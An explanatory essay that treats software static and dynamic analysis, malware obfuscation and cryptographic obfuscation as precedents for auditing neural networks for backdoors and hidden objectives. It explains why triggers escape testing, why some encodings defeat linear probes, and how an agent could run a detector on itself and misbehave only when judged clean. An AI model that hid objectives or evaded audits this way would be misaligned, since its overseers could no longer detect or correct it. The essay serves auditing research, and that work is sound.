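# Static and dynamic analysis in software security as a precedent for auditing AI models

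## Reading a program, running a program, and what each means for a neural network

Static and dynamic analysis are the two basic ways to find out what software does. In static analysis, an analyst examines the program without running it, using the source code if it is available and otherwise the compiled file. In dynamic analysis, the analyst runs the program on chosen inputs and observes what happens. Compiler writers and software testers use both, as do malware analysts, who look for harmful behaviour that an author has deliberately hidden.

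The distinction now also applies to auditing neural networks. A network may contain a *backdoor* (or trojan), a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the *trigger*, activates it. It may also have a *hidden objective*, a goal it does not disclose, which may or may not depend on a single trigger. An auditor who suspects either can inspect the network's files or run it, as a malware analyst would, and software security has decades of experience with how each approach fails. How much of that experience transfers depends on what counts as reading or running a network.

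### A program with a date in it

Suppose a text editor contains one extra line of code that deletes the user's documents if today's date is 1 April 2030. Security researchers call such code a *logic bomb*. A tester who runs the editor every day for a year before that date sees it only open and save files. The tester could set the clock forward, but would first have to suspect that the code depends on the date and guess roughly which date. An analyst who reads the source soon finds the line, which shows both the trigger date and the deletion.

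Reading is the better method for one short program, but an analyst with ten thousand programs to check has to write a tool to do the reading. A tool that tracked every possible value of every variable would never finish, so it drops detail. It may then report only that the editor can delete documents, which is also true of every file manager.

The two failures have standard names. A *false negative* is a harmful item that a detector passes, such as the editor that passed a year of daily tests. A *false positive* is a harmless item that a detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. People often confuse this rate with the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how rare harmful items are. Suppose one model in a group of 1,000 has a backdoor. A detector that catches it but also flags 1% of the clean models raises about eleven alarms,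 and about ten of them are false.

*Coverage* is the share of a program's possible behaviour, code or states that an analysis has examined. The choice of measure matters. A test on an ordinary day executes every line of the editor's start-up code except the deletion, so line coverage is nearly complete even though the test has missed the one line of interest.

In static analysis, a *sound* analysis is usually one that guarantees its results hold on every input and in every environment. If such an analysis certifies that a program never deletes documents, the program never will. But Kalhauge points out in *Introduction*, a set of course notes from the Technical University of Denmark, that the meaning shifts with the question. A sound certifier of good programs has no false negatives in the sense above, while a sound reporter of bugs has no false positives, because every bug it reports is real.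 Kalhauge prefers to speak of "may" and "must" analyses. A may analysis considers at least everything the program could do, so it can guarantee that something does not happen. A must analysis considers only things the program really does, so it can guarantee that something happens. An auditor who triggers a backdoor in a test has a must result. Showing that a model has no backdoor requires a may analysis, which ordinary testing cannot provide.

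### Ernst on what the two methods share

Ernst (2003) argues in *Static and dynamic analysis*, a four-page workshop paper, that the two methods differ less than they appear to. He still accepts most of the traditional view that static analysis is thorough but vague, while dynamic analysis is exact but narrow.

A static analyser builds a model of the program's state and works out how the program reacts to it. Users may supply any number of inputs, so the model has to represent many states at once, and the analyser keeps it manageable by abstraction, which means discarding information. For example, it may describe an absolute-value function as returning a non-negative value, or merely as returning a number. Dynamic analysis doesn't need this approximation because it runs the program. A check at run time can determine in a single machine cycle whether two pointers refer to the same place in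 memory, while determining this statically was, in Ernst's judgement, beyond the state of the art. However, dynamic results are hard to generalise. Unless the test inputs are representative, the analyst learns about the test suite instead of the program, and it can be hard to know which of the two a given finding describes.

Both methods directly consider only a subset of the program's possible executions. In dynamic analysis, the subset is the runs that took place. In static analysis, it results from the shortcuts that make the analysis feasible. Some tools consider only executions that go through each loop at most once, and others consider only data structures up to a fixed depth. In theory, either method could be perfect if a tester ran every input or a static analyser tracked the full state of every execution, but both run out of resources long before that. The methods also differ in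 how their users can describe the subset. A tester can list the exact runs but may struggle to state what they have in common, while the user of a static tool has a neat general description but may not know which real inputs fit it.

Ernst therefore suggests that analysts can run one method after the other, as when a compiler uses measurements of which code paths run most often to decide what to optimise. They can also build a dynamic counterpart to a static technique, or the reverse. Purify and LCLint, two 1990s tools for finding memory errors, apply essentially identical rules, but Purify checks the program as it runs and LCLint checks the source text. Ernst's more ambitious proposal is a hybrid analysis that gives up a little soundness and a little accuracy and lets users adjust the balance between them. He offers this as a direction for research and reports no such system.

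Ernst's argument sets aside whether an analysis assumes the worst about the executions outside its subset or ignores them. He calls this distinction important but separate from his main point, which is fair for a paper about software tools in general. But the distinction is central to finding deliberately hidden behaviour, because whoever hid the behaviour had every reason to place it among the executions the analyst would ignore.

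### Why no perfect detector exists

Even a better tool could not cover everything an ordinary program might do. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which concerns Turing-complete programming languages, those in which one can write any computation that a computer can perform. Nearly all general-purpose languages qualify. The theorem states that if some programs in such a language have a certain behavior and others lack it, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has that behavior. For example, no procedure can always determine whether a program will at some point delete the user's documents. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*.

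Fred Cohen, who began the formal study of computer viruses in the 1980s, gave a more concrete argument. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) supposes that a perfect detector D exists and describes a program that calls D on itself. The program does nothing if D reports that it is a virus, and infects other files if D reports that it is harmless. Either answer is wrong, so no perfect detector can exist. Cohen (1987) later published the theory and a series of experiments in a journal article, *Computer Viruses*.

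The self-contradicting program defeats a detector that examines code, and Cohen extends the conclusion to detectors that watch behaviour. A virus uses the same system services as any other program, and those services have legitimate uses. Even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under Cohen's definition. Only particular inputs set off its viral activity, so judging its behaviour requires judging the inputs by their appearance, which is again undecidable.

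What does this leave for people who have to detect viruses anyway? Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, an essay of 2017, warns against overstating the result. It shows that every detector which always answers must be wrong about some program. It does not rule out one that is right nearly all the time, and vendors in practice trade missed viruses against annoying false alarms. Evans adds that the theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could simulate it until it either stops or repeats itself. The number of states for a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory is 2 to the power of 131,072. (The essay gives this as an 81-digit number, which is far too low: it has more than 39,000 digits.)

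Spinellis (2002) found a similar gap between what is possible and what is feasible in a narrower task, recognizing mutated copies of one known virus of limited length. The task is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case. But a scanner that also flagged a few harmless files resembling the virus could run in time proportional to the length of the file it scans, and users would probably tolerate the false alarms.

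### One forward pass and a very large number

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are numbers fixed by training, and a large language model has billions of them. When the network processes an input, each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results, called *activations*, exist only while the network processes an input and vary between inputs. A single run through all the layers is a *forward pass*. In a language model, it produces a prediction of the next token, which is a word or part of one.

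Neither Rice's theorem nor Cohen's argument applies literally to a single forward pass on an input of limited length. The pass always ends after a limited number of operations, and it cannot call a detector on itself. Whether any input produces a precisely specified bad output is decidable, because there are only finitely many inputs and an auditor could in principle try them all.

Testing every possible trigger is also infeasible unless the trigger is short. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10, or 10^50, possible ten-token triggers. At a billion forward passes a second, a generous rate for a large model, testing them all would take about 3 × 10^33 years, even ignoring variations in the surrounding text. At the same rate, an auditor could test every three-token trigger in about twelve days.

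Methods cleverer than enumeration also have limits. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied a simpler form of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that reads a text and accepts or rejects it. They asked whether a procedure can decide, for any such network, if it accepts at least one text. For idealised networks with inputs of any length, no procedure can. If the input length is limited, the question becomes decidable, and is NP-complete or harder depending on how the limit is written. Restricting the network to numbers of fixed size, as real hardware does, also makes the question decidable, but Sälzer and colleagues describe the worst case as practically intractable. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) showed in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that, for transformers of fixed precision, the memory needed to decide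 this question can grow exponentially with the network's size. Both results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network might be easier. There is little practical work to go by, since only a few publications address the verification of transformers, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026).

The analysis changes again when a language model runs in a loop as an agent, reading its own earlier output, writing to files and calling tools for as many steps as the task takes. Sälzer and colleagues excluded encoder-decoder transformers, which generate output step by step, because earlier work had shown them to be Turing-complete, and so almost every question of this kind about them is undecidable. An agent that can execute code could even carry out Cohen's construction, by running a detector on a copy of itself and misbehaving only if the verdict is "clean".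 Any actual agent has finite memory and usually a limit on its steps, so Evans's qualification applies to it as well, and its auditor is in the same position as someone analysing ordinary software.

### Weights as a compiled program

Enumeration is a bad way to understand ordinary programs too, so programmers read the code instead. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah based an analogy for neural networks on this practice in June 2022. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled binary, the machine-readable file that remains after the source code and variable names are gone. The architecture corresponds to the processor that runs the binary, the activations to the program's memory, and a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, to a variable. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt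 to work out the algorithms inside a network, corresponds to reverse engineering. This analogy has shaped how the field describes itself. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses it to define the field, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete account of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

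Reading the weights appeals to an auditor because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length, while the weights are a finite description of everything the network does with those inputs. An auditor who understood the weights would not need to test the inputs.

Reading the weights of a one-unit network can be enough to determine everything it does. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2.5), where each input is 0 or 1 and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns everything else into zero. From the three weights of 1 and the constant of −2.5, a reader can work out without running the network that it outputs 0.5 when all three inputs are on and zero otherwise, because two active inputs add up to only 2. A tester who tries four of the eight possible inputs at random has an even chance of missing the only one that produces a nonzero output. With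 fifty inputs and a constant of −49.5, the reader can still find that input with one line of arithmetic, but the tester has about 10^15 combinations to try.

As with the editor's date check, reading the unit works better than running it. But the editor's source contains the word "date", while the unit's inputs are labelled only x1, x2 and x3, so the reader can tell that it responds to all three together but not what they represent. In a real network they would be activations from an earlier layer, which might represent a year, a topic, the language of the text, or nothing a person would recognise.

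Olah points out that a statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, researchers can understand a weight only if they understand the activations it connects. Reverse engineers of software have to work out what each location in memory stands for, which is easier because programs usually keep one thing in one place. Neurons are harder to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In special cases, such as very simple transformers built from attention layers alone, researchers can avoid the problem by describing all the operations in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. For other models, Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

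### Four ways to audit a network

An auditor usually finds out what x1 stands for by running the network on many texts and noting which ones make x1 large. This is dynamic analysis, even though the auditor is looking inside the model. The usual distinction between looking inside a model and testing it from outside therefore doesn't match the distinction between static and dynamic analysis, so it helps to sort audit methods by what the auditor does.

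| Method | What the auditor does | Does the model run? | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-only inspection | Looks for signs of hidden behaviour in the parameters alone | No | Behaviour whose parameters look ordinary until one knows what they connect |
| Instrumented execution | Records or alters activations while the model processes chosen inputs | Yes | Activations that none of the chosen inputs produce |
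| Behavioural testing | Judges the model by its outputs alone | Yes | Behaviour on every input left untried |
| Trigger inversion | Searches, usually by optimisation, for an input that would activate a suspected backdoor | Yes, many times | Triggers outside the form the search assumes |

Weight-only inspection is the nearest counterpart of static analysis. Behavioural testing is dynamic analysis, and its large-scale form is *fuzzing*, which means running a program on very many generated inputs. Trigger inversion combines the two. It uses the weights to calculate which change to an input would bring the model closer to the suspected behaviour, then runs the model to check. Its nearest relative in software is *symbolic execution*, in which an analyst runs a program on unknowns instead of values and solves for the inputs that reach a given branch. The unit from the previous example shows how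 trigger inversion can stall. If the inputs can vary continuously and the search starts with all three at zero, the output is zero and stays zero under any small change, so the search has no indication of which way to change the inputs.

Most interpretability research is a form of instrumented execution. The best-known tool is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. In malware analysis, according to *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025), whether evidence is static or dynamic depends mainly on where the data comes from. A list of the calls that a program makes to the operating system is dynamic evidence if an analyst captured it during a run, and static evidence if the analyst extracted it from the file. By that rule, recorded activations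 are dynamic evidence, even though they come from inside the model. The findings hold for the inputs that researchers chose and for similar inputs.

Probes and most other interpretability tools therefore have the same coverage problem as dynamic analysis. If none of the auditor's texts contains the trigger, the model never produces the activations that would reveal the backdoor.

Earlier comparisons between software and models tend to overlook this. *The H-Elena Trojan Virus to Infect Model Weights* (2025) describes static and dynamic analysis of ordinary code and then presents checks for models. One check groups training examples by their activations in the final layer, where poisoned examples often form a separate cluster. Another searches for inputs that cause malicious output. Both require running the model, and the clustering works because the poisoned examples, including the trigger,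 are already in the data. An auditor who receives a finished model without its training data cannot use this clustering check. The paper concludes that nothing like an antivirus exists yet for language-model weight files.

Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, come closer to a true static method. They survey backdoors that an attacker builds into a network's architecture, which retraining the weights does not remove, and they distinguish two defences, "static graph inspection" and "dynamic fuzzing". An architecture is a diagram of operations that an engineer can read. Inspection can catch an obvious extra branch, but it often misses designs that spread the logic over several branches. Human reviewers also miss inserted branches. In a user study that the survey cites, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one.

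Instrumented execution can still reveal things that behavioural testing misses. The three-input unit outputs zero when two of its inputs are on, just as it does when none are. But the sum before the ReLU is −0.5 with two inputs on and −2.5 with none, so an auditor who records it has a reason to try switching on the third. Activations can therefore reveal that a test has come close to a trigger when the output gives no sign of it, provided the auditor knows which of millions of units to watch. The advantage is likely to be larger for a hidden objective, which can influence a model's computation on everyday requests without a trigger. Its traces may then appear in activations recorded during those requests, whereas with a ten-token trigger there may be nothing to record until someone types the ten tokens.

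## Opaque constants in malware and hard-to-read encodings in networks

The date check in the text editor was easy to find by reading because its author had not disguised it. Malware authors usually disguise their code through *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Obfuscation is a large part of why malware analysts do not rely on reading alone. Neural networks are also hard to read, although in most cases nobody set out to make them so. Running a program undoes much of its obfuscation, but it is less clear whether running a network makes its encodings easier to understand.

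### Signatures and maps

Early virus scanners searched files for a *signature*, a sequence of bytes typical of a known virus. In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, Christodorescu and Jha (2003) tested whether simple changes to a virus could defeat such scanners. They altered four viruses, including Chernobyl, which overwrote hard disks in the late 1990s, without changing how the viruses behaved. They inserted instructions that do nothing, and they rearranged the code, adding jumps to preserve the order of execution. Three commercial scanners (Norton, McAfee and Command) recognised all four original viruses but none of the altered ones. Inserting the do-nothing instructions was enough to make Norton miss Chernobyl.

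Christodorescu and Jha's own prototype, SAFE, caught all four altered viruses. It first builds a *control-flow graph*, a map of the program in which each node is a block of instructions and each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. The map makes it easy to ignore superfluous jumps and do-nothing instructions. But they had designed SAFE to handle these disguises, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against a virus writer who knows that it depends on the map.

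### A constant that only execution reveals

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, took the position of that virus writer. Compiled programs contain many fixed numbers, such as the address a jump leads to or a variable's location in memory. Moser and colleagues replaced these numbers with *opaque constants*, pieces of code that always produce the same number but are written so that a static analyser cannot work out the number.

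In the simple version, the code mixes in a random value that it fetches at run time, then cancels out the randomness over 32 passes through a loop. An analyser that follows both branches on each pass doubles the number of candidate values each time, reaching up to about four billion, so it has to approximate and loses the exact value. An analyst who knows this technique could teach a tool to handle it, so Moser and colleagues also built a version based on a problem known to be hard.

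A 3-satisfiability (3SAT) problem is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations. Solving it means deciding whether some assignment of values makes at least one item in every clause true. Three variables allow eight different clauses, each of which rules out exactly one of the eight possible assignments, so a list of all eight has no solution. A person can check this by hand, but the number of assignments doubles with each added variable. 3SAT is NP-complete, like the virus-matching task that Spinellis studied.

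The obfuscated program contains a formula chosen to have no solution. At run time the program fills in the variables at random and sets one bit to 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. The bit is always 0, but an analyser can be sure of this only by proving that the formula has no solution. A static tool that could always find the bit's exact value could therefore also solve 3SAT.

This kind of hardness concerns the worst case. The formulas that Moser and colleagues call large have a little over 200 clauses, which a modern solver handles easily. In practice, it is harder to recognise that a stretch of machine code is a formula, and to do so at thousands of places in one program. The analyst also can't rely on running each stretch a few times and checking that the answer never changes. Some of the formulas have a solution, which an earlier part of the program supplies at the right moment,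 so a stretch run in isolation can give the wrong value.

When a program uses opaque constants to compute the destination of each jump, the analyser can't determine where the edges of the control-flow graph lead. The same technique hides which library functions the program calls and prevents the analyser from connecting where the program stores a value to where it uses it.

Moser and colleagues tested this on three well-known worms, using four commercial scanners that all recognised the originals. Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three obfuscated versions, while McAfee and AntiVir missed one each. The remaining detections depended at least partly on signatures in the worms' data, which the obfuscation did not change and a malware author could easily encrypt.

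Moser and colleagues also tested a research detector that looked for behaviour rather than byte patterns, in this case a program finding its own file and copying it elsewhere. It too missed all three worms after obfuscation, partly because its disassembler, the tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions, could not follow the jumps. When they turned off the obfuscation of the jumps, the detector still could not tell which library functions the worms called. Even if it had identified the calls, it could not have confirmed that the one finding the file and the one copying it concerned the same file.

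The obfuscated programs were on average more than three times their original size, and up to thirty times with large formulas. Processor-intensive programs took about 50% longer to run. Neither increase would deter someone whose program runs on other people's computers. A single worm is enough to show that the detector can fail, but three are too few to estimate how often such evasion works. Moser and colleagues had not seen these techniques in real malware.

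"Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection" concluded that dynamic analysis is a necessary complement to static analysis. An opaque constant can hide the address of a jump only until the program runs. The processor needs the actual address to make the jump, so an analyst watching the program run sees it too.

### Packing, and what execution leaves out

The most common disguise in practice is *packing*. A packed program carries its harmful code in compressed or encrypted form, with a small routine that restores it in memory. Roundy and Miller (2010) report in *Hybrid Analysis and Control of Malware* that 75% of malware is packed. Static analysis finds the routine and a block of apparently meaningless data. Anti-virus software therefore runs the program in an emulator and scans its memory repeatedly. Christodorescu and Jha explain that this works because the virus has to appear there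 in decrypted form at some point.

Some programs unpack themselves in stages or overwrite their own code, so little of it is visible at any one moment. Roundy and Miller's tool handles this by alternating static and dynamic analysis. It reads whatever code is visible and places monitors at the jumps whose destinations it cannot resolve. Then it lets the program run until it reaches new code, pauses it, and reads the new code before any of it executes. Because the static analysis shows where the program could reach unread code, the tool monitors about a hundredth as many places as earlier tools that watched every jump and every write to memory. It is a working example of what Ernst proposed in general terms, with each method covering a specific gap in the other.

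Running malware can leave some of its code unexecuted, since it may wait for a command from its author's server. Tofighi-Shirazi and Elbaz-Vincent (2019), in *Defeating Opaque Predicates Statically through Machine Learning and Binary Analysis*, give this as one reason to return to static methods. They targeted *opaque predicates*, which are closely related to opaque constants. An opaque predicate is a branch condition that always has the same result, although the code makes this hard to see. They described each condition symbolically and trained a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, to separate opaque conditions from ordinary ones.

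The classifier was right in 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the obfuscation software. On one of the hardest constructions, it found 85% of the opaque predicates, compared with 52% for a tool using dynamic symbolic execution and 10% for a static tool that relied on a solver. However, the classification tests contained as many opaque conditions as ordinary ones. In a program with few opaque conditions, a larger share of those it flagged would be false alarms. A classifier trained on one obfuscator's output also did poorly on output from another that used different constructions, so the method works on kinds of obfuscation that analysts already have examples of.

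### Encodings that nobody designed

Moser and colleagues remark that the limits of static analysis matter less when looking for bugs in honest programs, which nobody wrote to resist analysis. Networks fall between malware and honest programs. An adversary could choose an encoding to defeat inspection, and cryptographers have proofs about how far that can go, but networks are usually hard to read because of how they are trained. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on a task, and a readable arrangement has no advantage over an unreadable one that performs equally well.

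In *superposition*, a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, or a pattern across many neurons. The directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers read them only linearly.

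Superposition explains why a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. It is a mild form of obscurity, because an auditor who knows the right direction can still read the feature with a linear probe. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent features as directions. The strong version covers every feature, and if it is true, linear tools would be enough to find anything a network represents.

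### A sequence stored by magnitude

A small example shows how the strong version could fail. Suppose a network has to store three symbols, each either +1 or −1, in a single number. It could multiply the first by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16, and add the results. The sequence +1, −1, +1 becomes 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. The number is positive, so the first symbol was +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second was −1. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third was +1.

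A linear probe on this number can only compare it with a threshold. The best threshold identifies the first symbol in all eight possible sequences, the second in at most six, and the third in at most five, which is barely better than guessing. The number encodes all three symbols, but a reader can recover the third only after removing the first two.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found that small networks learn this kind of code without being explicitly trained to use it. They call it an onion representation, because a reader has to peel off one layer to reach the next. They studied gated recurrent units, networks that read a sequence one token at a time and carry a fixed-length list of numbers, the state, from each step to the next. The task was to read up to nine random tokens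 from a set of 30 and then repeat them. After the last token is read, the state is the network's only record of the sequence. They trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers, and even the smallest repeated 95% of the test sequences exactly.

To find out how the state stores the tokens, the researchers altered it and let the network continue. If an intervention correctly locates the third token, changing that part of the state should make the network repeat the same sequence with only the third token changed. Their first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. The second was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. Interventions based on either hypothesis worked for large networks and failed completely for the smallest.

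Csordás and colleagues formed the third hypothesis after looking at the gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In a large network, individual channels closed abruptly at different positions, but in a small one, all the channels closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. To replace a token, the researchers then added the difference between the new token and the old one, scaled by position.

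| Intervention, by size of state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Difference scaled by position (onion) | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Probes, which only read the state, gave similarly lopsided results. For networks with a state of size 64, a linear probe recovered the full sequence 1% of the time, and a more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, recovered it 4% of the time. A probe built to peel off one layer at a time reached 97%.

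Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a lack of space. A separate direction for each combination of token and position would require about 300 directions in a 64-dimensional space, while the onion code needs only 30, used at different scales. Their control experiment suggests that lack of space is only part of the explanation. Networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence also solved the task, and a linear probe decoded 89% of their sequences. Feeding back each output token lets a network subtract it and move on to the next layer of the onion code. How a network stores information therefore seems to depend on how it will use that information as well as on the space available.

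Recurrent networks with a 64-dimensional state are very different from large language models, and an onion code suits only information that the network needs in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not look for such codes in transformers. They suspect that large models may be under similar pressure because they must fit very many features into comparatively few dimensions, but they did not measure this. They do show that standard linear tools can reveal almost nothing about information that a network plainly has and uses.

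### How often language models depart from directions

Later evidence from language models is mixed, but less worrying overall. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects findings for and against the hypothesis. Researchers found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers in two-digit addition arranged in a spiral in three other models. The survey lists many properties that matter more to an auditor as linear, including truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and deception. However, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other recent work reporting that refusal and truthfulness each take up several dimensions instead of one.

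These departures are less of a problem than the onion code. The seven days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, and a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a linear probe for "Tuesday" would still work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that single directions approximate many features well enough to be useful. Linear probes have also detected some backdoors that researchers planted.

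A linear probe can also fail because the researcher tested for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and two co-authors on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which looks like evidence of a non-linear code. Linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy.

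Published research probably overstates how linearly models represent features, because researchers mostly look with linear tools. Lee and colleagues list six papers that report counterexamples and several dozen that assume linearity to justify a method. They also point out that the mathematical arguments for linear features apply only to a model's last layer, but the clearest linear features appear in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained the mismatch. One study in their survey found that common associations, such as between a country and its capital, had a linear form, while rarer ones, such as between a company and its chief executive, did not. That study concerned ordinary facts, but a model may also see a backdoor's trigger rarely in training, so the finding gives at least some reason for caution about using linear methods to find one.

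The most detailed example in a commercial model involves a small task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to keep count of the characters in the current line. It represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, then twist the curve to estimate how much room is left. Finally, the model arranges these estimates so that a single flat boundary separates "break" from "continue". Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the activations.

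### Whether execution undoes the encoding

A packed program has to restore its ordinary instructions before they run because the processor can execute only a fixed instruction set. An opaque constant has to turn into a real address for the same reason. The processor's manufacturer publishes the instruction set, so an analyst can read the restored code.

Anyone who can run a network can record every activation exactly, so execution reveals the values, as Moser and colleagues say it does for programs, but it doesn't reveal what they mean. In Olah's comparison, the architecture corresponds to the processor, but it specifies only multiplications, additions and a few other operations, not which pattern of activations stands for Tuesday. Later layers can use a pattern because they developed together with the layers that produce it, and no layer has to translate it for the next into a form that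 an auditor knows.

In the small recurrent networks, Csordás and colleagues could not have read the sequence by watching the 64 numbers at every step, because at no step were all nine tokens legible at once. Each token became legible only when the network output it. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the decision to break the line ends up in a simple linear form, while the character count behind it stays on its curve.

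A network therefore has to convert its encodings into readable form only where it produces an output, and only as far as the output requires. That may be enough for an auditor to detect a backdoor, since a triggered model does something the auditor can see. But a model with a hidden objective may give an ordinary answer that serves the objective, and then the objective itself never has to appear in readable form.

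Software has a closer counterpart to this than packing. Some obfuscators translate a program into a private byte-code and ship it with an interpreter, so the original instructions never reappear, even in memory. Tofighi-Shirazi and Elbaz-Vincent list this technique as a limit of their method when it is the last step of the obfuscation. The interpreter consists of ordinary instructions and assigns a definite operation to each code, so an analyst can still reverse-engineer it, but a network has no such list of operations to recover.

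An auditor who cannot read an encoding can still judge the model by its outputs, but only on the inputs tested. Causal interventions can reveal somewhat more. The auditor copies the activations at one point in the model from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. This can show where the model carries a piece of information, even if the auditor does not know how it is encoded. The two runs need inputs that differ in that information, so for a backdoor, one input would have to contain the trigger.

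Non-linear probes can in principle read any encoding, but a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a property from whatever the activations contain, even if the network never computes it. Some researchers have kept their probes linear for this reason. Causal methods have a similar problem. In these methods, researchers propose an algorithm, map its variables to the network's activations, and check that changing a variable through the map alters the output as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions and with no limit on the map's complexity, one can match any network to any algorithm.

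Sutter and colleagues also did this in practice, in one test using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". With non-linear maps, untrained language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task perfectly. An untrained model cannot have learned the algorithm, so the map must have supplied it. Allowing only linear maps removes this problem but brings back the risk of missing an onion code. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a point in between.

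A sensible control is to run the same probe or map on an untrained copy of the network, because if it succeeds there, its success on the trained network is uninformative. The map's complexity gives another hint, since simpler maps were enough as training went on in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Neither check is conclusive. Csordás and colleagues' scaled intervention used a simple map and worked on more than 90% of sequences even in the largest networks, which have been shown to keep each position in its own linear subspace.

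Flexibility alone isn't enough either, since the general-purpose probe recovered only 4% of the sequences. The successful probe had the right structure because Csordás and colleagues had looked at the gates and guessed the code. They had also generated the sequences themselves, so they could check every token the probe returned. An auditor looking for a hidden objective can't check the probe's output against a known answer for the model under audit, so it is hard to tell whether the probe has found the objective or has just learned to output one.

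## What cryptography proves about hiding behaviour from an inspector

Opaque constants give a malware author no guarantee that a better tool won't work them out. Cryptographers try to prove that every efficient analysis will fail, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. An analysis is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Cryptographers have studied program obfuscation this way since around 2000, and some now apply the same methods to machine-learning models.

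### The virtual black box

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) defines the strongest kind of obfuscation, under which static analysis of a program would add nothing to behavioural testing. An obfuscator takes a program and returns another that computes the same function and is not vastly larger or slower. It has the *virtual black-box* property if anyone who can efficiently work something out from the new program's code could also have worked it out by running the program on inputs of their choice.

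Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves this for every program, even if it only has to hide the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Their counterexample uses two short programs that share two secret strings, α and β, of perhaps 100 random bits each. The first program, C, returns β if its input is α, and a string of zeros otherwise. The second program, D, takes another program's code as input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

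Someone who can run both programs but can't see their code would have to guess α to get anything but zeros out of C, and each guess has a one in 2^100 chance of being right. D returns 0 for every program they are likely to write, because they know neither string. They therefore can't tell C from a dummy program that always returns zeros.

Someone who has the code can feed C to D. D runs C on α, gets β and returns 1, whereas it would return 0 for the dummy. Scrambling the code makes no difference, because the scrambled C must still turn α into β and the scrambled D must still check for it. Someone without the code can't do this, because D needs a program as its input and they have none to give it.

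Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can protect, adding one input bit that selects which of the two runs. Anyone with the code can split it back into C and D and give one to the other as input.

The proof needs a further step for circuits, because a circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length, as a forward pass does, and the obfuscated C might be too long to fit into D. Barak and colleagues replaced D with a version that gives out the bits of α in encrypted form, performs logical operations on encrypted bits, and reports whether a set of encrypted bits decrypts to β. Someone with the code of C can then run it on the encrypted bits of α, one operation at a time, without seeing α. The argument assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, efficient obfuscators could not exist without one-way functions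 either, so the result needs no assumption for efficient obfuscators.

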